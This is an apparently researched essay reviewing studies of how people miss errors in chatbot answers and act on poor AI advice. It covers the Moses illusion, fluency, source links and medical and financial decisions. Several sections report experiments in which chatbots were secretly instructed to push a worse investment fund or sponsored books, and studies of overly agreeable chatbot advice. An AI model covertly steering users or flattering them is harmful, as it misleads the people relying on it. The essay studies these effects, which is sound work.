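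The ice in the burn answer is easy to miss as an error, like Moses in the ark question, because ice is cold and cooling a burn is right. Advice to use a hot-water bottle would be easier to notice as wrong, like Nixon.

Chatbots probably make more errors of the Moses kind, because developers train LLMs to predict likely text. Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Plausibility as Failure* that this training rewards plausibility over truth. Chatbots have also shown the illusion themselves. In *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?*, Cai, Duan and colleagues (2023) found that an early ChatGPT missed more errors when the wrong word was close in meaning to the right one. It was more likely to overlook the error when a question called Snoopy a cat than when it called him a mouse. That model is too old to show whether today's chatbots would catch such errors.

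### False statements in a mostly accurate text

Readers can also absorb an error and repeat it later. In *Creating illusions of knowledge*, Fazio, Barber and colleagues (2013) asked people general-knowledge questions and two weeks later gave them stories containing errors, such as the claim that Franklin invented the light bulb. Some people repeated the errors in a later test, even when they had known the correct facts before reading.

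In *Reducing reliance on inaccurate information*, Rapp, Hinze and colleagues (2013) gave 28 students a 19-page story whose characters discussed 16 topics, such as whether seat belts save lives. The characters made true statements about half of the topics and false ones about the rest, so the story resembled a partly correct answer. The students then judged whether statements on the same topics were true in everyday life.

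Students judged 29.4% of the statements wrongly when the story had given the false version, and 14.5% when it had given the true one. A separate group, who read an unrelated story, also got 14.5% wrong, so the false statements had doubled the error rate and the true ones had made no difference. Most students should have known the true version already, since an average of 92% of a similar group had picked it in a preliminary survey.

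The characters also gave reasons for the false claims, for example that a seat belt might trap someone who needs to get out of a car. The burn answer also gives a reason for using ice, which is that it draws out the remaining heat. This could make a reader doubt a half-remembered warning against ice.

In a second experiment, Rapp and colleagues asked another 28 students to correct, in pencil, any statement they thought was wrong. Even with this instruction, students edited an average of only 4.25 of the eight false statements, and they made about 1.2 edits to the eight true ones. If leaving a statement alone counts as accepting it, they accepted about 85% of the true statements and 47% of the false ones, a discrimination (the difference between the two rates) of 0.38.

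Looking for errors seems to have protected students somewhat. In the later test, these students misjudged 18.5% of statements after reading false versions and 14.1% after reading true ones. This gap was much smaller than in the first experiment, but the difference between the two experiments was not statistically conclusive. Students also made fewer mistakes on the false statements they had edited (10.7%) than on those they had missed (26.4%), but they may already have known more about the ones they edited.

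These studies used fiction, which people may read less critically than advice they intend to follow. But *The Consequences of Reading Inaccurate Information* attributes the effect to ordinary processes of memory and comprehension, which people also use when they read a chatbot's answer.

### How sound advice and smooth prose lend credit to the rest

The halo effect is the tendency to let a good impression of one quality affect judgements of other qualities. The psychologist Edward Thorndike described it in 1920, after noticing that army officers' ratings of their subordinates' intelligence, physique and leadership correlated too closely to be independent. If the effect extends to chatbot answers, people should accept the same wrong recommendation more often when the advice around it is good.

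Ramesh, Daneshzand and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognitive Demands and Strategies While Using Off-The-Shelf AI Conversational Agents*, asked 15 people to think aloud while using GPT-4o to look into two of six hypothetical health problems, such as migraines or insomnia. Six participants read the first few lines to see whether the chatbot had understood their question. If those lines repeated their details correctly, they felt more confident that the rest would stay on track, although a chatbot can restate a question perfectly and still answer it badly.

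Oliveira and colleagues had people rate several chatbots' answers in three rounds. The raters often mixed up separate criteria, such as whether an answer was correct, relevant or well supported. As the tasks became denser, they relied more on surface features and accepted well-written but wrong answers. The researchers changed both the tasks and the rating forms between rounds, so the results don't show which change caused this. To test directly for a halo effect, a study could show some readers an error among good recommendations and other readers the same error among poor ones.

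Researchers have more directly tested fluency, the ease with which people can read and process a text. In *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions*, Song and Schwarz (2008) printed Moses questions in an easy or a difficult font. People noticed more of the faulty questions in the difficult font, but they also gave fewer correct answers to the sound ones. In both cases they relied less on the first answer that came to mind. A difficult font therefore makes people more cautious, but that doesn't mean it helps them tell faulty questions from sound ones.

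Repetition also makes a statement easier to process, or more fluent, and people are more likely to believe statements they have seen before. Researchers disagree about whether knowledge prevents this. *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* (2015) reports that people sometimes relied on fluency even when they knew the right answer. *Rethinking Knowledge’s Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) challenges that account with two experiments on 324 people, which support a model in which people draw on knowledge before fluency. If that model is right, fluency should mainly mislead people who don't know the subject, including many who ask a chatbot for advice.

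In the burn answer, the correct advice about running water comes first, and the ice follows in the same clear, practical style.

### How minor items weaken serious ones

Adding unimportant items to a list can make the important ones seem less serious. Sivanathan and Kakkar (2017), in *The Unintended Consequences of Argument Dilution in Direct to Consumer Drug Advertisements*, showed this in six experiments with 3,059 people in the United States, where drug advertisements have to list side effects.

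In one experiment, people read about an invented sleeping drug that could cause memory loss, depression, severe liver problems and suicidal thoughts. On average, they rated the severity of its side effects at 5.85 out of 7. Other participants saw the same list with headache and dry mouth added, and their average rating was 5.52. The two extra side effects made the drug slightly worse, but people judged it milder.

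Sivanathan and Kakkar attribute the lower rating to people averaging the items instead of adding them up. But people don't seem to have weighted every item equally. With equal weights, and ratings of 2 each for a headache and a dry mouth, the average would have fallen to about 4.6. When the researchers printed the serious side effects in large, bold red type, the rating returned to 5.84.

In another experiment, people heard a real antidepressant advertisement, either in full or without three minor side effects. Those who heard the full version rated the drug's side effects as less severe even though they remembered more of the serious ones, so inattention doesn't explain the effect. Overall, the effect was modest, at 0.29 standard deviations, and in several experiments the extra side effects did not directly change how attractive people found the drug.

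The participants rated severity and did not look for errors, so applying these results to chatbots is an extrapolation. The closest parallel is an answer that lists an urgent warning sign with several trivial ones. Averaging could also make a harmful recommendation seem less important when the rest of the answer is good. For example, a reader who averages the five items in the burn answer might judge it decent advice overall, despite the ice.

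### The cost of checking

Checking takes time, and most checks find nothing wrong. If 2% of a chatbot's claims are wrong, a user who checks claims at random will need 50 checks, on average, to find one error. In Huang and Hong's study, people took 82 seconds per item when they had search results to consult. At that rate, 50 checks take about 68 minutes, and checking every claim in a 30-claim answer takes 41 minutes.

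A check is worth making if

p × h > c

where p is the probability that the claim is wrong, h is the harm that finding the error would prevent and c is the cost of the check. With p at 2%, the harm has to be more than 50 times the cost. For a recipe, it may be reasonable not to check at all. For a drug dose, p × h can be much larger than c, but users will still skip the check if they don't realise how much harm an error could do. As chatbots become more accurate, p falls and the effort needed to find each remaining error rises.

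Background knowledge makes checking easier because people know where to look. The two German medical students who doubted ChatGPT's diagnosis had to ask only about the age limit for one disease. Someone who knows nothing about a subject has no reason to suspect one claim more than another, so they must check every claim or pick some at random.

Studies of reading suggest that people benefit from looking things up but seldom do it. Schwee's *Reading, Inaccurate Information, and Learning in the Age of AI* describes a 2020 experiment by Donovan and Rapp in which some readers could search online while reading a text with errors. These readers later repeated fewer of the errors than readers who couldn't search, although few of them searched much. Warning them about errors led to more searches but didn't further reduce the number of errors they repeated, possibly because the extra searches weren't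 about the false statements.

To save effort, five people in the study by Ramesh and colleagues focused on bold headings or highlighted phrases, four went straight to the closing summary, and three scanned for words such as "doctor" or "blood test". With each shortcut, users can miss an error or an important condition in the text they skip. Five participants compared answers with familiar websites such as the Mayo Clinic's. Three asked the chatbot for its sources, but these were sometimes research papers they couldn't follow.

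Even when people read everything, they may not know which parts matter. Eight of the 15 participants were unsure how to interpret long blocks of text that did not mark the most important points. One worried about starting with the first cause on a list and becoming convinced it was right. The study used fictional cases and had no planted errors, so it shows how people read chatbot answers but does not measure how many mistakes they miss.

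Five checks of the burn answer, at 82 seconds each, would take about seven minutes. A user who scanned the answer for the word "doctor" would find it, but might not question the advice to wait until the pain is unbearable.

### Judging the adviser instead of the advice

People may decide how far to trust the chatbot and then treat all its recommendations alike. Psychologists who study advice often measure its influence with a quantity called the weight of advice:

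Weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose someone plans to hold a burn under the tap for 5 minutes, a chatbot recommends 20, and they settle on 10. The weight of advice is (10 − 5)/(20 − 5), or one third. A weight of zero means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of one means they adopted it completely.

People who judge only the adviser should give sound and unsound advice about the same weight on average, while people who judge each recommendation should give the unsound advice less. An average across all the advice can't distinguish between these possibilities. The measure also needs a numerical answer, so it suits questions like "how many minutes?" better than "should I use ice?".

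The experiments by Jones and colleagues come closest to a test with a chatbot. Students became warier of an assistant that had been wrong before, but were no better at judging its next argument.

Five of the 15 people in the study by Ramesh and colleagues also tested the adviser before sharing personal details. They asked questions such as "what are migraines?" to see whether the answers matched what they already knew. If the answers didn't match, they held back further information.

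A correct answer to an easy trial question is weak evidence that a chatbot is good. Suppose a good chatbot answers 99% of such questions correctly and a poor one 95%. A correct answer then multiplies the odds that the chatbot is good by only 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04. Someone who tested a chatbot by asking whether to run a burn under water, and got the right answer, would learn almost nothing about whether its advice on putting ice on the burn is reliable.

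Trusting the adviser as a whole can still be a reasonable strategy. *More than true or false* lists base rates, meaning how often information is true in general, among the cues people use to judge a statement. When almost all of a chatbot's claims are right, people who try to pick out the wrong ones can easily reject more right claims than wrong ones. The students with pencils edited about 53% of the false statements and up to 15% of the true ones. At those rates, someone who read 100 claims, two of them wrong, would catch about one error and reject up to 15 correct claims. The number of false alarms would probably be lower, because some of the students' edits only changed the style. Still, trying to pick out the errors would be worthwhile only if the reader cared much more about avoiding an error than about losing a piece of good advice.

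### Inability or lack of effort?

Readers may miss an error because they can't recognise it or because they don't try hard enough. Paying them to be accurate should help if the problem is lack of effort.

Speckmann and Unkelbach tested this with 613 students in two experiments. Each student answered 40 multiple-choice questions, 20 of which were faulty in the same way as the Moses question. The options included "don't know" and one for questions with no answer. Some students gained 15 or 30 cents for each correct answer and lost the same amount for each wrong one, so they could earn up to €6 or €12 on top of a flat €4.

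| Maximum bonus | Fell for faulty question | Recognised faulty question | Said "don't know" to faulty question | Answered sound question correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.6% | 43.8% | 8.8% | 78.6% |
| €6 | 41.2% | 44.8% | 11.4% | 77.7% |
| €12 | 38.9% | 45.7% | 11.9% | 77.4% |

With €12 at stake, students fell for about one fewer of the 20 faulty questions. They said "don't know" more often but did not recognise significantly more of the faulty questions. Lack of knowledge can't explain most of the errors either. In a separate experiment, Speckmann and Unkelbach counted only questions on facts that participants could supply when asked directly, such as who built the ark. Participants still fell for 52% of the faulty ones.

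Warnings and simpler text haven't helped much either. Marsh and Fazio (2006), in *Learning errors from fiction*, found that readers absorbed as many errors from a story with a warning as without one. Simpler language, which should have left them more attention for spotting errors, made no difference. But readers absorbed fewer errors when they had to press a key each time they noticed one. Rapp and colleagues add that rereading a story or reading it more slowly has also failed to help, and that such measures sometimes made readers rely more on the errors.

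Rushing people doesn't necessarily make them worse at judging what is true. *Judging fast and slow* (Nadarevic, Schnuerch and Stegemann, 2021) reports three experiments in which time pressure did not increase people's tendency to believe repeated statements. Shaw and Nave's 30-second limit had no clear effect on how well people told a chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones.

These results suggest that many readers have the relevant knowledge but don't compare it with each statement. Pressing a key or correcting a text makes them do so, but when they are given only a general warning or extra time, they read as usual. How recently they learned the fact may also matter. In the experiments described in *Recent study, but not retrieval, of knowledge protects against learning errors*, people studied the correct answers, or recalled them from memory, before reading a misleading story. Only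 studying the answers protected them from the errors.

Effort matters more when people can work out the answer for themselves. That may be why rewards and feedback helped Shaw and Nave's participants, who could solve their puzzles through careful reasoning alone. Northwestern University's *David Rapp on why misinformation sticks* also reports a 2025 study in which thinking about accuracy helped people resist false information on social media.

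Trying harder or being reminded to check doesn't give readers a fact they never knew. A person who has never heard that ice harms burns could study the answer for an hour, and the only sign of a problem would be that the advice to use ice conflicts with the advice to use water that is "not cold". They would have to realise that they need to check an outside source.

People's views of their own abilities may not help them notice the wrong part of the advice. Participants in the study by Ramesh and colleagues scored an average of 16 out of 19 on a questionnaire about how well they monitor and control their own thinking. But once they began using the chatbot, most had trouble describing their symptoms, and about half were unsure what to make of its long answers.

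## Do people go on to act on the poor recommendations?

People often act on poor recommendations, at least in experiments where a mistake has minor consequences. When a chatbot promoted the worse of two investment funds, the share of people who chose the better one fell from 64% to 34%. There is less evidence from everyday life. Most people say they follow a chatbot's personal advice, but researchers have rarely checked whether they did, or what happened when the advice was poor. People also ignore sound advice, and the resulting harm is harder to see.

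### From belief to action

A reader can believe that ice helps a burn and intend to use it, but still not do so because the freezer is empty. Another may doubt the advice and try it anyway because the pain is bad. Studies of belief or intention therefore give only indirect evidence about action. From the least direct to the most direct, researchers have used five kinds of evidence:

1. People rate advice as valid, trustworthy or convincing.
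2. People say what they would do, often in an imagined situation.
3. People make a choice in an experiment, usually with small real consequences.
4. People report later what they did in their own lives.
5. A medical test, a purchase record or another independent source shows what they did.

The order is only rough, because experiments record choices accurately but in an artificial setting, while people's own reports are about real life but depend on their memory and honesty.

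Advice can convince people without changing what they do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people how they would split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with GPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and the rest got no advice. Participants rated the chatbot as more trustworthy than the human advisers and its advice as more convincing. But average donations were £25.80 with the chatbot, £28.30 with a human adviser and £30.40 with no advice, and these differences could be due to chance.

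One possible reason is that the chatbot affirmed what people were planning in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. The decision had no right answer, so the experiment doesn't test what people do with poor advice.

Stanford University (2026) describes a study in *Science* in which chatbots' overly agreeable advice about personal conflicts left users more convinced that they were right and less empathetic.

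### What readers of inaccurate medical answers said they would do

People seem about as willing to follow inaccurate medical answers as accurate ones. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024, published in *NEJM AI* in 2025), Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues had GPT-3 answer 150 questions that patients had asked doctors on the website HealthTap. One patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would cure air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no, while GPT-3 said it might.

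Four doctors judged whether each of GPT-3's answers was accurate, giving 3 points for yes, 2 for maybe and 1 for no. Answers totalling 9 points or fewer counted as low in accuracy, and 44% did. One yes and three maybes add up to 9, so an answer could count as low in accuracy even if no doctor called it inaccurate.

The doctors also seem to have known that an AI wrote the answers. In a separate comparison, doctors who knew the source rated AI answers less accurate than doctors' answers, while doctors who didn't know rated the two about equally. Some of the "low-accuracy" answers may therefore have been partly correct, or even sound.

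The researchers then showed members of the public 30 answers of each kind without naming the source. Each of the 96 participants included in the analysis saw ten answers and imagined being the patient.

| Participants' response | Accurate AI answers | Low-accuracy AI answers | Doctors' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged the answer valid | 95% | 87% | 81% |
| Would follow the advice (1 to 5) | 4.00 | 3.85 | 3.68 |
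| Would look for more information (1 to 5) | 3.65 | 3.88 | 3.94 |
| Would seek medical attention (1 to 5) | 3.56 | 3.66 | 3.42 |

The differences in the last three rows could be due to chance. If judging an answer valid counts as following it, discrimination between accurate and inaccurate AI answers was only 0.08.

People who plan to follow an answer may still check it first. After low-accuracy answers, participants were about as inclined to look for more information as to follow the advice. They were about equally inclined to seek medical care after all three kinds of answer, although the paper warns that low-accuracy answers lead people to seek unnecessary care. Seeing a doctor may also be the best way for someone to discover that an answer is wrong.

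GPT-3 is now several generations old. Its answers averaged about 40 words, too short to include many separate recommendations, so the study provides little evidence about how people choose among the items in a long answer.

### Personal advice that people said they followed

The largest study of what people do after a conversation with a chatbot is a UK AI Security Institute trial, reported in *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025). In the trial, 2,302 people in the UK talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies.

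Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, as did 59.5% of the control group, whose chatbot had also made suggestions. Part of the higher figure may therefore reflect people's general readiness to try a chatbot's ideas, or to say they have. The percentages also don't show how much of the advice people followed, since someone who tried only one suggestion out of five could truthfully say they had followed the advice.

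People who said right after the conversation that they intended to follow the advice were more likely to report later that they had followed it. This gives some support to studies that measure intention, such as Shekar and colleagues', although people who remember making a plan may also want to appear to have kept it.

In Luettgau and colleagues' trial, more than 60% of people reported following the advice even when the problem was severe or the advice had large consequences. The researchers conclude that people don't adjust their reliance to the stakes. But following sound advice about a serious problem isn't a mistake, and the researchers' later review found potentially harmful advice in only 0.09% of GPT-4o's messages. An automated filter blocked harmful messages before participants saw them. Without it, 22 participants would have seen at least one potentially harmful message. The trial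 therefore shows that people readily follow ordinary advice, but not how they respond to poor advice.

The advice had no lasting benefit compared with a chat about hobbies. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem reported slightly lower well-being than those who had discussed hobbies, but this difference had disappeared by the follow-up. People who followed the advice improved more than those who didn't, but the same was true of people who followed advice about hobbies. People who were ready to change something in their lives may have been more likely both to follow advice and to feel better.

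### Choosing the worse investment

An experiment on index funds comes closer to testing action on poor advice, because one option was always worse and participants' pay depended on which they chose. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) had a final sample of 3,700 people. Of these, 2,300 acted as investors and the rest as advisers or banks. Investors received 100 units of experimental money in each of six periods and decided how much to invest each time. They then chose between two funds that tracked the same invented index.

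Fund A charged 2 units for each purchase and 9% of the final value. Fund B charged 6 units and 3%. For someone who invests x units each time, the amounts left after fees, before any growth, are:

Fund A: (x − 2) × 0.91

Fund B: (x − 6) × 0.97

Both amounts then grow or shrink by the same factor, so which fund is better does not depend on the market. At x = 100, Fund A leaves 89.18 units and Fund B leaves 91.18. Fund A is better for anyone investing up to 66 units, and Fund B is better for anyone investing 67 or more.

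Without advice, 63.7% of investors chose the better fund. A second group consulted a chatbot running on GPT-5 mini, which the researchers had secretly instructed to promote a randomly chosen fund. A third group consulted another participant, who earned a commission if the investor chose a particular fund.

| Adviser | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one | Discrimination |
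|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, neutral presentation | 87.2% | 34.4% | 0.22 |
| Chatbot, presented as the bank's | 90.0% | 35.2% | 0.25 |
| Another participant | 80.1% | 48.8% | 0.29 |

When the neutral chatbot promoted the worse fund, 65.6% of investors chose it. About 36% would have done so without advice, so the chatbot raised the share by 29 percentage points.

Investors who used the bank's chatbot knew that another participant, representing the bank, would receive a bonus that depended on their choice. This disclosure made no detectable difference. It gave them a reason to be suspicious of the advice, but they did not know which fund would trigger the bonus.

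The experiment measures how persuasive a chatbot is, not how often it gives bad advice. When the researchers asked the same model to identify the better fund without telling it to promote either, it was right in 99% of 1,000 tests.

The stakes were also tiny. Under the payment rule, choosing the worse fund cost an investor less than 9 pence on average, while participants earned an average of £4.46. Few people would spend long checking advice to save a few pence. They might check more carefully when investing a real pension, though failing to check would also cost them far more.

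### Advertisements inside answers

Advertising can influence which product people choose without their noticing. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book to receive after the study. The researchers had randomly labelled a fifth of the books "sponsored" in their own records. On an ordinary search page that listed these books first, 22.4% of people chose one. When a chatbot actively promoted them, 61.2% did, and only 22.3% of that chatbot's users said they had noticed any bias.

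The researchers warned another group about the promotion and marked the sponsored books. In that group, 55.5% still chose a sponsored book, a drop that could be due to chance.

Because the researchers picked the sponsored books at random, these books were not inherently poor recommendations. Most participants' preferences were also probably weak and easy to change. When they could swap their book for $1, between 61% and 70% of each group took the dollar, although the books in the catalogue cost an average of $7.40. Salvi and colleagues nonetheless see a sign of genuine conviction, because people whose chatbot had promoted the sponsored books kept their choice about as often as everyone else.

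An older study, *GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024), suggests that few people act on an advertisement even when it interests them. Its 179 participants used chatbots running on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o, most of which worked product recommendations into their answers. About half of the people whose chatbot displayed a "sponsored" notice missed it. Of the roughly 120 people who received advertisements, 27 asked the chatbot more about an advertised product, but only seven people in the whole study clicked on any link. Twenty-one said they would use some of the chatbot's suggestions in real life, such as a meal plan or tips for baking bread, but these included people who had seen no advertisements.

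A shopping experiment with more money at stake also suggests that advice affects spending. According to ProMarket, 265 people each received €15 to buy an item of clothing on Amazon and could keep whatever they didn't spend. Those who used a chatbot for advice tended to spend more than those who used ordinary search, but didn't get better products.

### Harm outside the laboratory

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes the best-documented case of someone acting on a chatbot's dangerous suggestion. A 60-year-old man had read that table salt was bad for him and wanted to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced his salt with sodium bromide bought online. Three months later he went to hospital, convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. He developed hallucinations and spent three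 weeks there with bromide poisoning.

The doctors never saw his conversation. When they asked ChatGPT themselves what could replace chloride, the answer included bromide and a note that context mattered, but no specific health warning. Bromide can replace chloride for some purposes, such as cleaning, so suggesting it can be reasonable in answer to a chemistry question but dangerous in answer to one about food.

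A blood test confirmed that the man had taken bromide, which is much stronger evidence that he acted than any survey provides. But the main evidence that ChatGPT gave him the idea is his own account, and one case can't show how often people come to harm this way.

Surveys cover many more people but usually measure whether they use chatbots, not whether they follow the advice. Greubel and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of 836 British retail investors in which 54% had used AI for information about investments and 43% said they would use it when deciding where to invest. Neither figure shows how many bought what a chatbot recommended, or whether those investments were good.

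Company polls about harm are weaker evidence still. *AI Chatbots Aren't Immune To Giving Bad Money Advice, Studies Find* (FA Magazine, 2025) reports that 19% of respondents to a Pearl.com survey said they had lost more than $100 because of bad AI advice. The figure was 27% among Generation Z, the youngest adults. Each of these losses counts only if the advice was bad when the chatbot gave it, the person followed it, and following it caused the loss. Respondents can easily misjudge whether the advice was bad, because a sensible investment can also lose money. Without a comparison group, the poll also can't show whether the same people would have lost less by asking a friend or deciding alone. Pearl.com offers answers from human experts, so it has a commercial interest in doubts about AI.

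### Ignoring sound advice

Some people reject advice that would have helped them. In the index-fund experiment, 12.8% of investors chose the worse fund even though the neutral chatbot was promoting the better one. About 36% would have chosen the worse fund without advice, so the chatbot failed to help roughly a third of the people who needed it, assuming its advice put nobody off the better fund. The human advisers failed to help more than half of this group.

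In the same experiment, good advice raised the share of correct choices by 23.6 percentage points, and bad advice lowered it by 29.3. Getting advice therefore leads to more correct choices than ignoring chatbots altogether if the chatbot recommends the better fund more than about 55% of the time (29.3/(23.6 + 29.3)). The equivalent threshold in Shaw and Nave's first puzzle study was lower, at 36%, because fewer people there were right without advice.

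GPT-5 mini was right 99% of the time when it had no instruction to promote a fund. If investors found that honest advice equally persuasive, it would raise the share of correct choices from 64% to about 87%. Someone who refused on principle to listen to a chatbot would give up that improvement to avoid a 1% chance of bad advice.

In everyday life it is harder to tell whether ignoring advice is a mistake. About a quarter of the people who discussed a problem in Luettgau and colleagues' trial did not report following the advice. Almost none of the advice was harmful, but harmless advice can still be useless, or impossible to follow for someone with little time or money. In the Oxford trial, participants left out correct conditions that the chatbot had mentioned, but this didn't always lead them to choose the wrong level of care.

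People may also reject a sound recommendation because the reason given for it is poor. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people seldom adopted an AI's moral advice when it came with a bad justification. This would protect people when the advice is also bad. But someone told to cover a burn with cling film because it keeps heat in might notice that the reason is wrong and leave the burn uncovered.

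Harm from ignoring correct advice rarely appears in case reports or polls. Doctors can trace bromide poisoning to a strange purchase and ask the patient where the idea came from. If someone has a heart attack at home after dismissing a chatbot's advice to call an ambulance, nobody may learn that the chatbot was right. So published cases probably make overreliance look more common, relative to underreliance, than it is.

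### When a doctor or a second source catches the error

Many people consult someone else before or after they act on a chatbot's advice, which gives them another chance to discover a mistake. In *More than Decision Support* (Cao, Ji and colleagues, 2026), 25 patients kept diaries of how they used chatbots over four weeks of seeking healthcare. They used them to prepare for appointments, understand what clinicians had told them and negotiate decisions about their care. When a patient brings a chatbot's advice to an appointment, the clinician can object to it before it does any harm. However, the researchers had told all the patients that chatbots should supplement medical care and not replace it, so these patients may have been more careful than most.

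A doctor can help only if the patient mentions the advice in time. The man poisoned by bromide had been eating it for three months before he went to a hospital, and he did not at first tell the staff about his diet. Ice could damage a fresh burn within minutes. If a pension saver picks the wrong fund, an adviser may have years to notice the higher fees, though the losses grow in the meantime.

Other sources can also fail to expose an error, as with the current NHS page on burns, which doesn't mention ice.

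People may also stick with a choice after learning that someone steered them towards it. At the end of their experiment, Salvi and colleagues revealed which books were sponsored and offered the dollar again. In the groups whose chatbot had promoted these books, the share of people keeping their choice fell by about 5 percentage points, so roughly one in seven of those who had kept their book changed their minds. For most of the others, keeping the book may have been reasonable, since they could still have wanted to read a sponsored book.

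## Which features of an answer change how far people follow it?

People tend to follow a chatbot's answer more when it includes an explanation or has a friendly tone, whether or not the answer is right. In the main experiment on this question, links to sources led people to follow right answers more and wrong answers less, although most never opened a link. Hedges such as "I'm not sure" make readers more doubtful, which helps only if the chatbot hedges where it is likely to be wrong. Researchers have mostly tested these features on answers that were entirely right or entirely wrong. There is much less evidence on how the number and order of recommendations affect whether people follow them.

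### Explanations and sources

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, began by watching 16 people use ChatGPT in June 2024. Each person thought aloud while answering three questions: one on general knowledge, one on health or law, and one on math. They could send ChatGPT as many messages as they liked and open any sources it gave, but they couldn't search the web themselves.

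ChatGPT's first reply was right in 34 of 48 cases, wrong in 13, and gave no answer in one. Participants agreed with 33 of the 34 right answers and 9 of the 13 wrong ones, a difference of about 28 percentage points. They then retried the same questions with follow-up prompts, such as asking for a step-by-step explanation or telling ChatGPT that it was wrong. Their final answer changed in only 3 of 47 cases, and in two of those ChatGPT had switched to the right answer. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8.

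Checking sources seemed to help more. In one question, participants had to work out how many grains of rice would lie on the last square of a Go board if each square held twice as many as the one before. ChatGPT used the wrong board size, and one participant accepted its answer until they found the mistake by checking a source. Over both rounds, participants who checked sources when ChatGPT was wrong reached the right answer seven times and kept ChatGPT's wrong answer four times.

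Kim and colleagues then tested the effects of explanations and sources in an experiment with 308 adults in the United States. Each person answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil (slightly less than half do). For each question, they saw one prepared response from an invented chatbot called Theta, which was right half the time. Some responses gave only the answer, while others added a one-paragraph explanation, three links or both. The researchers had asked ChatGPT to write explanations justifying both the right and the wrong answers. The links came from the AI search engine Perplexity, and the pages were real, relevant and mostly accurate.

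| Format of the response | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.11 |
| With an explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.05 |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.05 |
| With an explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.03 |

When answers came without sources, adding an explanation raised agreement with right answers by 11 percentage points and with wrong ones by 4.6. The difference between these increases could be due to chance, so it isn't clear that explanations helped participants tell right answers from wrong ones. Participants also rated how well each response justified its answer, on a scale of 1 to 7. Responses with explanations scored 5.52 when the answer was right and 5.51 when it was wrong.

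Adding sources alone raised people's agreement with right answers by 6.2 points and lowered their agreement with wrong ones by 10 points. The difference was statistically reliable, and it improved discrimination between right and wrong answers by 0.16.

### Why people followed wrong answers more often than right ones

In the two formats without sources, discrimination was negative, but that doesn't mean people were drawn to errors. The researchers had tested 32 questions on 50 other people and kept 12 that fewer than half of them answered correctly, so most participants would probably have guessed Theta's wrong answer anyway.

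The experiment had no group without a chatbot, so the share of participants who would have been right without help is unknown. If it was 44.5%, an answer from Theta on its own was equally persuasive whether it was right or wrong. Seeing the right answer would have raised the share who chose it from 44.5% to 67.2%, and seeing the wrong answer would have raised the share who chose it from 55.5% to 78.2%, a gain of 22.7 points in each case. The four formats can still be compared fairly with each other because they all used the same questions.

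The format with the best discrimination may not lead to the most right decisions. If the chatbot is right with probability q, the share of right decisions is:

Share right = q × P(follow | right) + (1 − q) × (1 − P(follow | wrong))

Theta was right half of the time, and people made the most right decisions when its answers came with sources but no explanation. Adding an explanation to the sources would lead to more right decisions if a chatbot were right more than about 57% of the time, because people would reject fewer right answers. If a chatbot were right 95% of the time and people responded as they did to Theta, they would make the right choice 77% of the time with both sources and an explanation, 75% with only an explanation, 71% with only sources and 65% with neither.

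Leaving out an explanation or sources can cause underreliance. In their comments, 28 participants said they had gone against Theta when it gave no explanation, and 29 said they had done so when it gave no sources. One called the lack of links "a red flag".

### How often people opened the sources

Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source, while 45 clicked every time they could. Participants opened at least one link in 26% of the responses that included links. In the think-aloud study the figure was 64%, perhaps because a researcher was watching.

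When Theta was wrong, 37.0% of the people who clicked gave the right answer, compared with 24.2% of those who had links but ignored them. When Theta was right, the figures were 81.7% and 74.8%. Discrimination was therefore about 0.19 for those who clicked and −0.01 for those who didn't. People chose whether to click, so part of the difference may come from the kind of people who check sources. People spent an average of 2.1 minutes on a question when they opened a source and 1.1 minutes when they didn't.

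Among those who clicked, 63% still gave the wrong answer when Theta was wrong. They may have opened a page without finding the relevant fact, or found it and trusted Theta's explanation more.

Some participants said that links alone made an answer more credible. This could be harmful when the links are broken or don't support the answer, but the experiment didn't include poor sources. The dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues gives some reason for concern, since physicians more often gave up a correct answer when they thought a source supported the chatbot's wrong one.

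Explanations may also discourage people from looking further. When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, 65% of participants wanted to ask it a follow-up question, compared with 28% when the wrong answer came with an explanation. A user who doesn't ask loses a chance to discover the mistake, although a chatbot might also repeat it in its reply.

### Answers that contradict themselves

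Three of the 12 explanations that ChatGPT wrote for wrong answers contradicted the answer they were supposed to support. One was for the answer that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but it gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes 49.5%. Another was for the answer that skin contains more water than the lungs, but it gave figures of 64% for skin and 83% for lungs. The third was for the answer that the platypus is the only mammal that doesn't give birth to live young, but it mentioned echidnas, which also lay eggs.

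Most responses in the experiment did not mix sound and unsound claims, but some set correct facts beside a false conclusion. Participants followed 69.7% of these mixed responses, compared with 83.3% of wrong answers with consistent explanations. In the think-aloud study, people who noticed a contradiction often asked more questions to resolve it. One person saw ChatGPT give two different years for Tesla's first car, checked the facts one by one over three more rounds, and reached the right answer.

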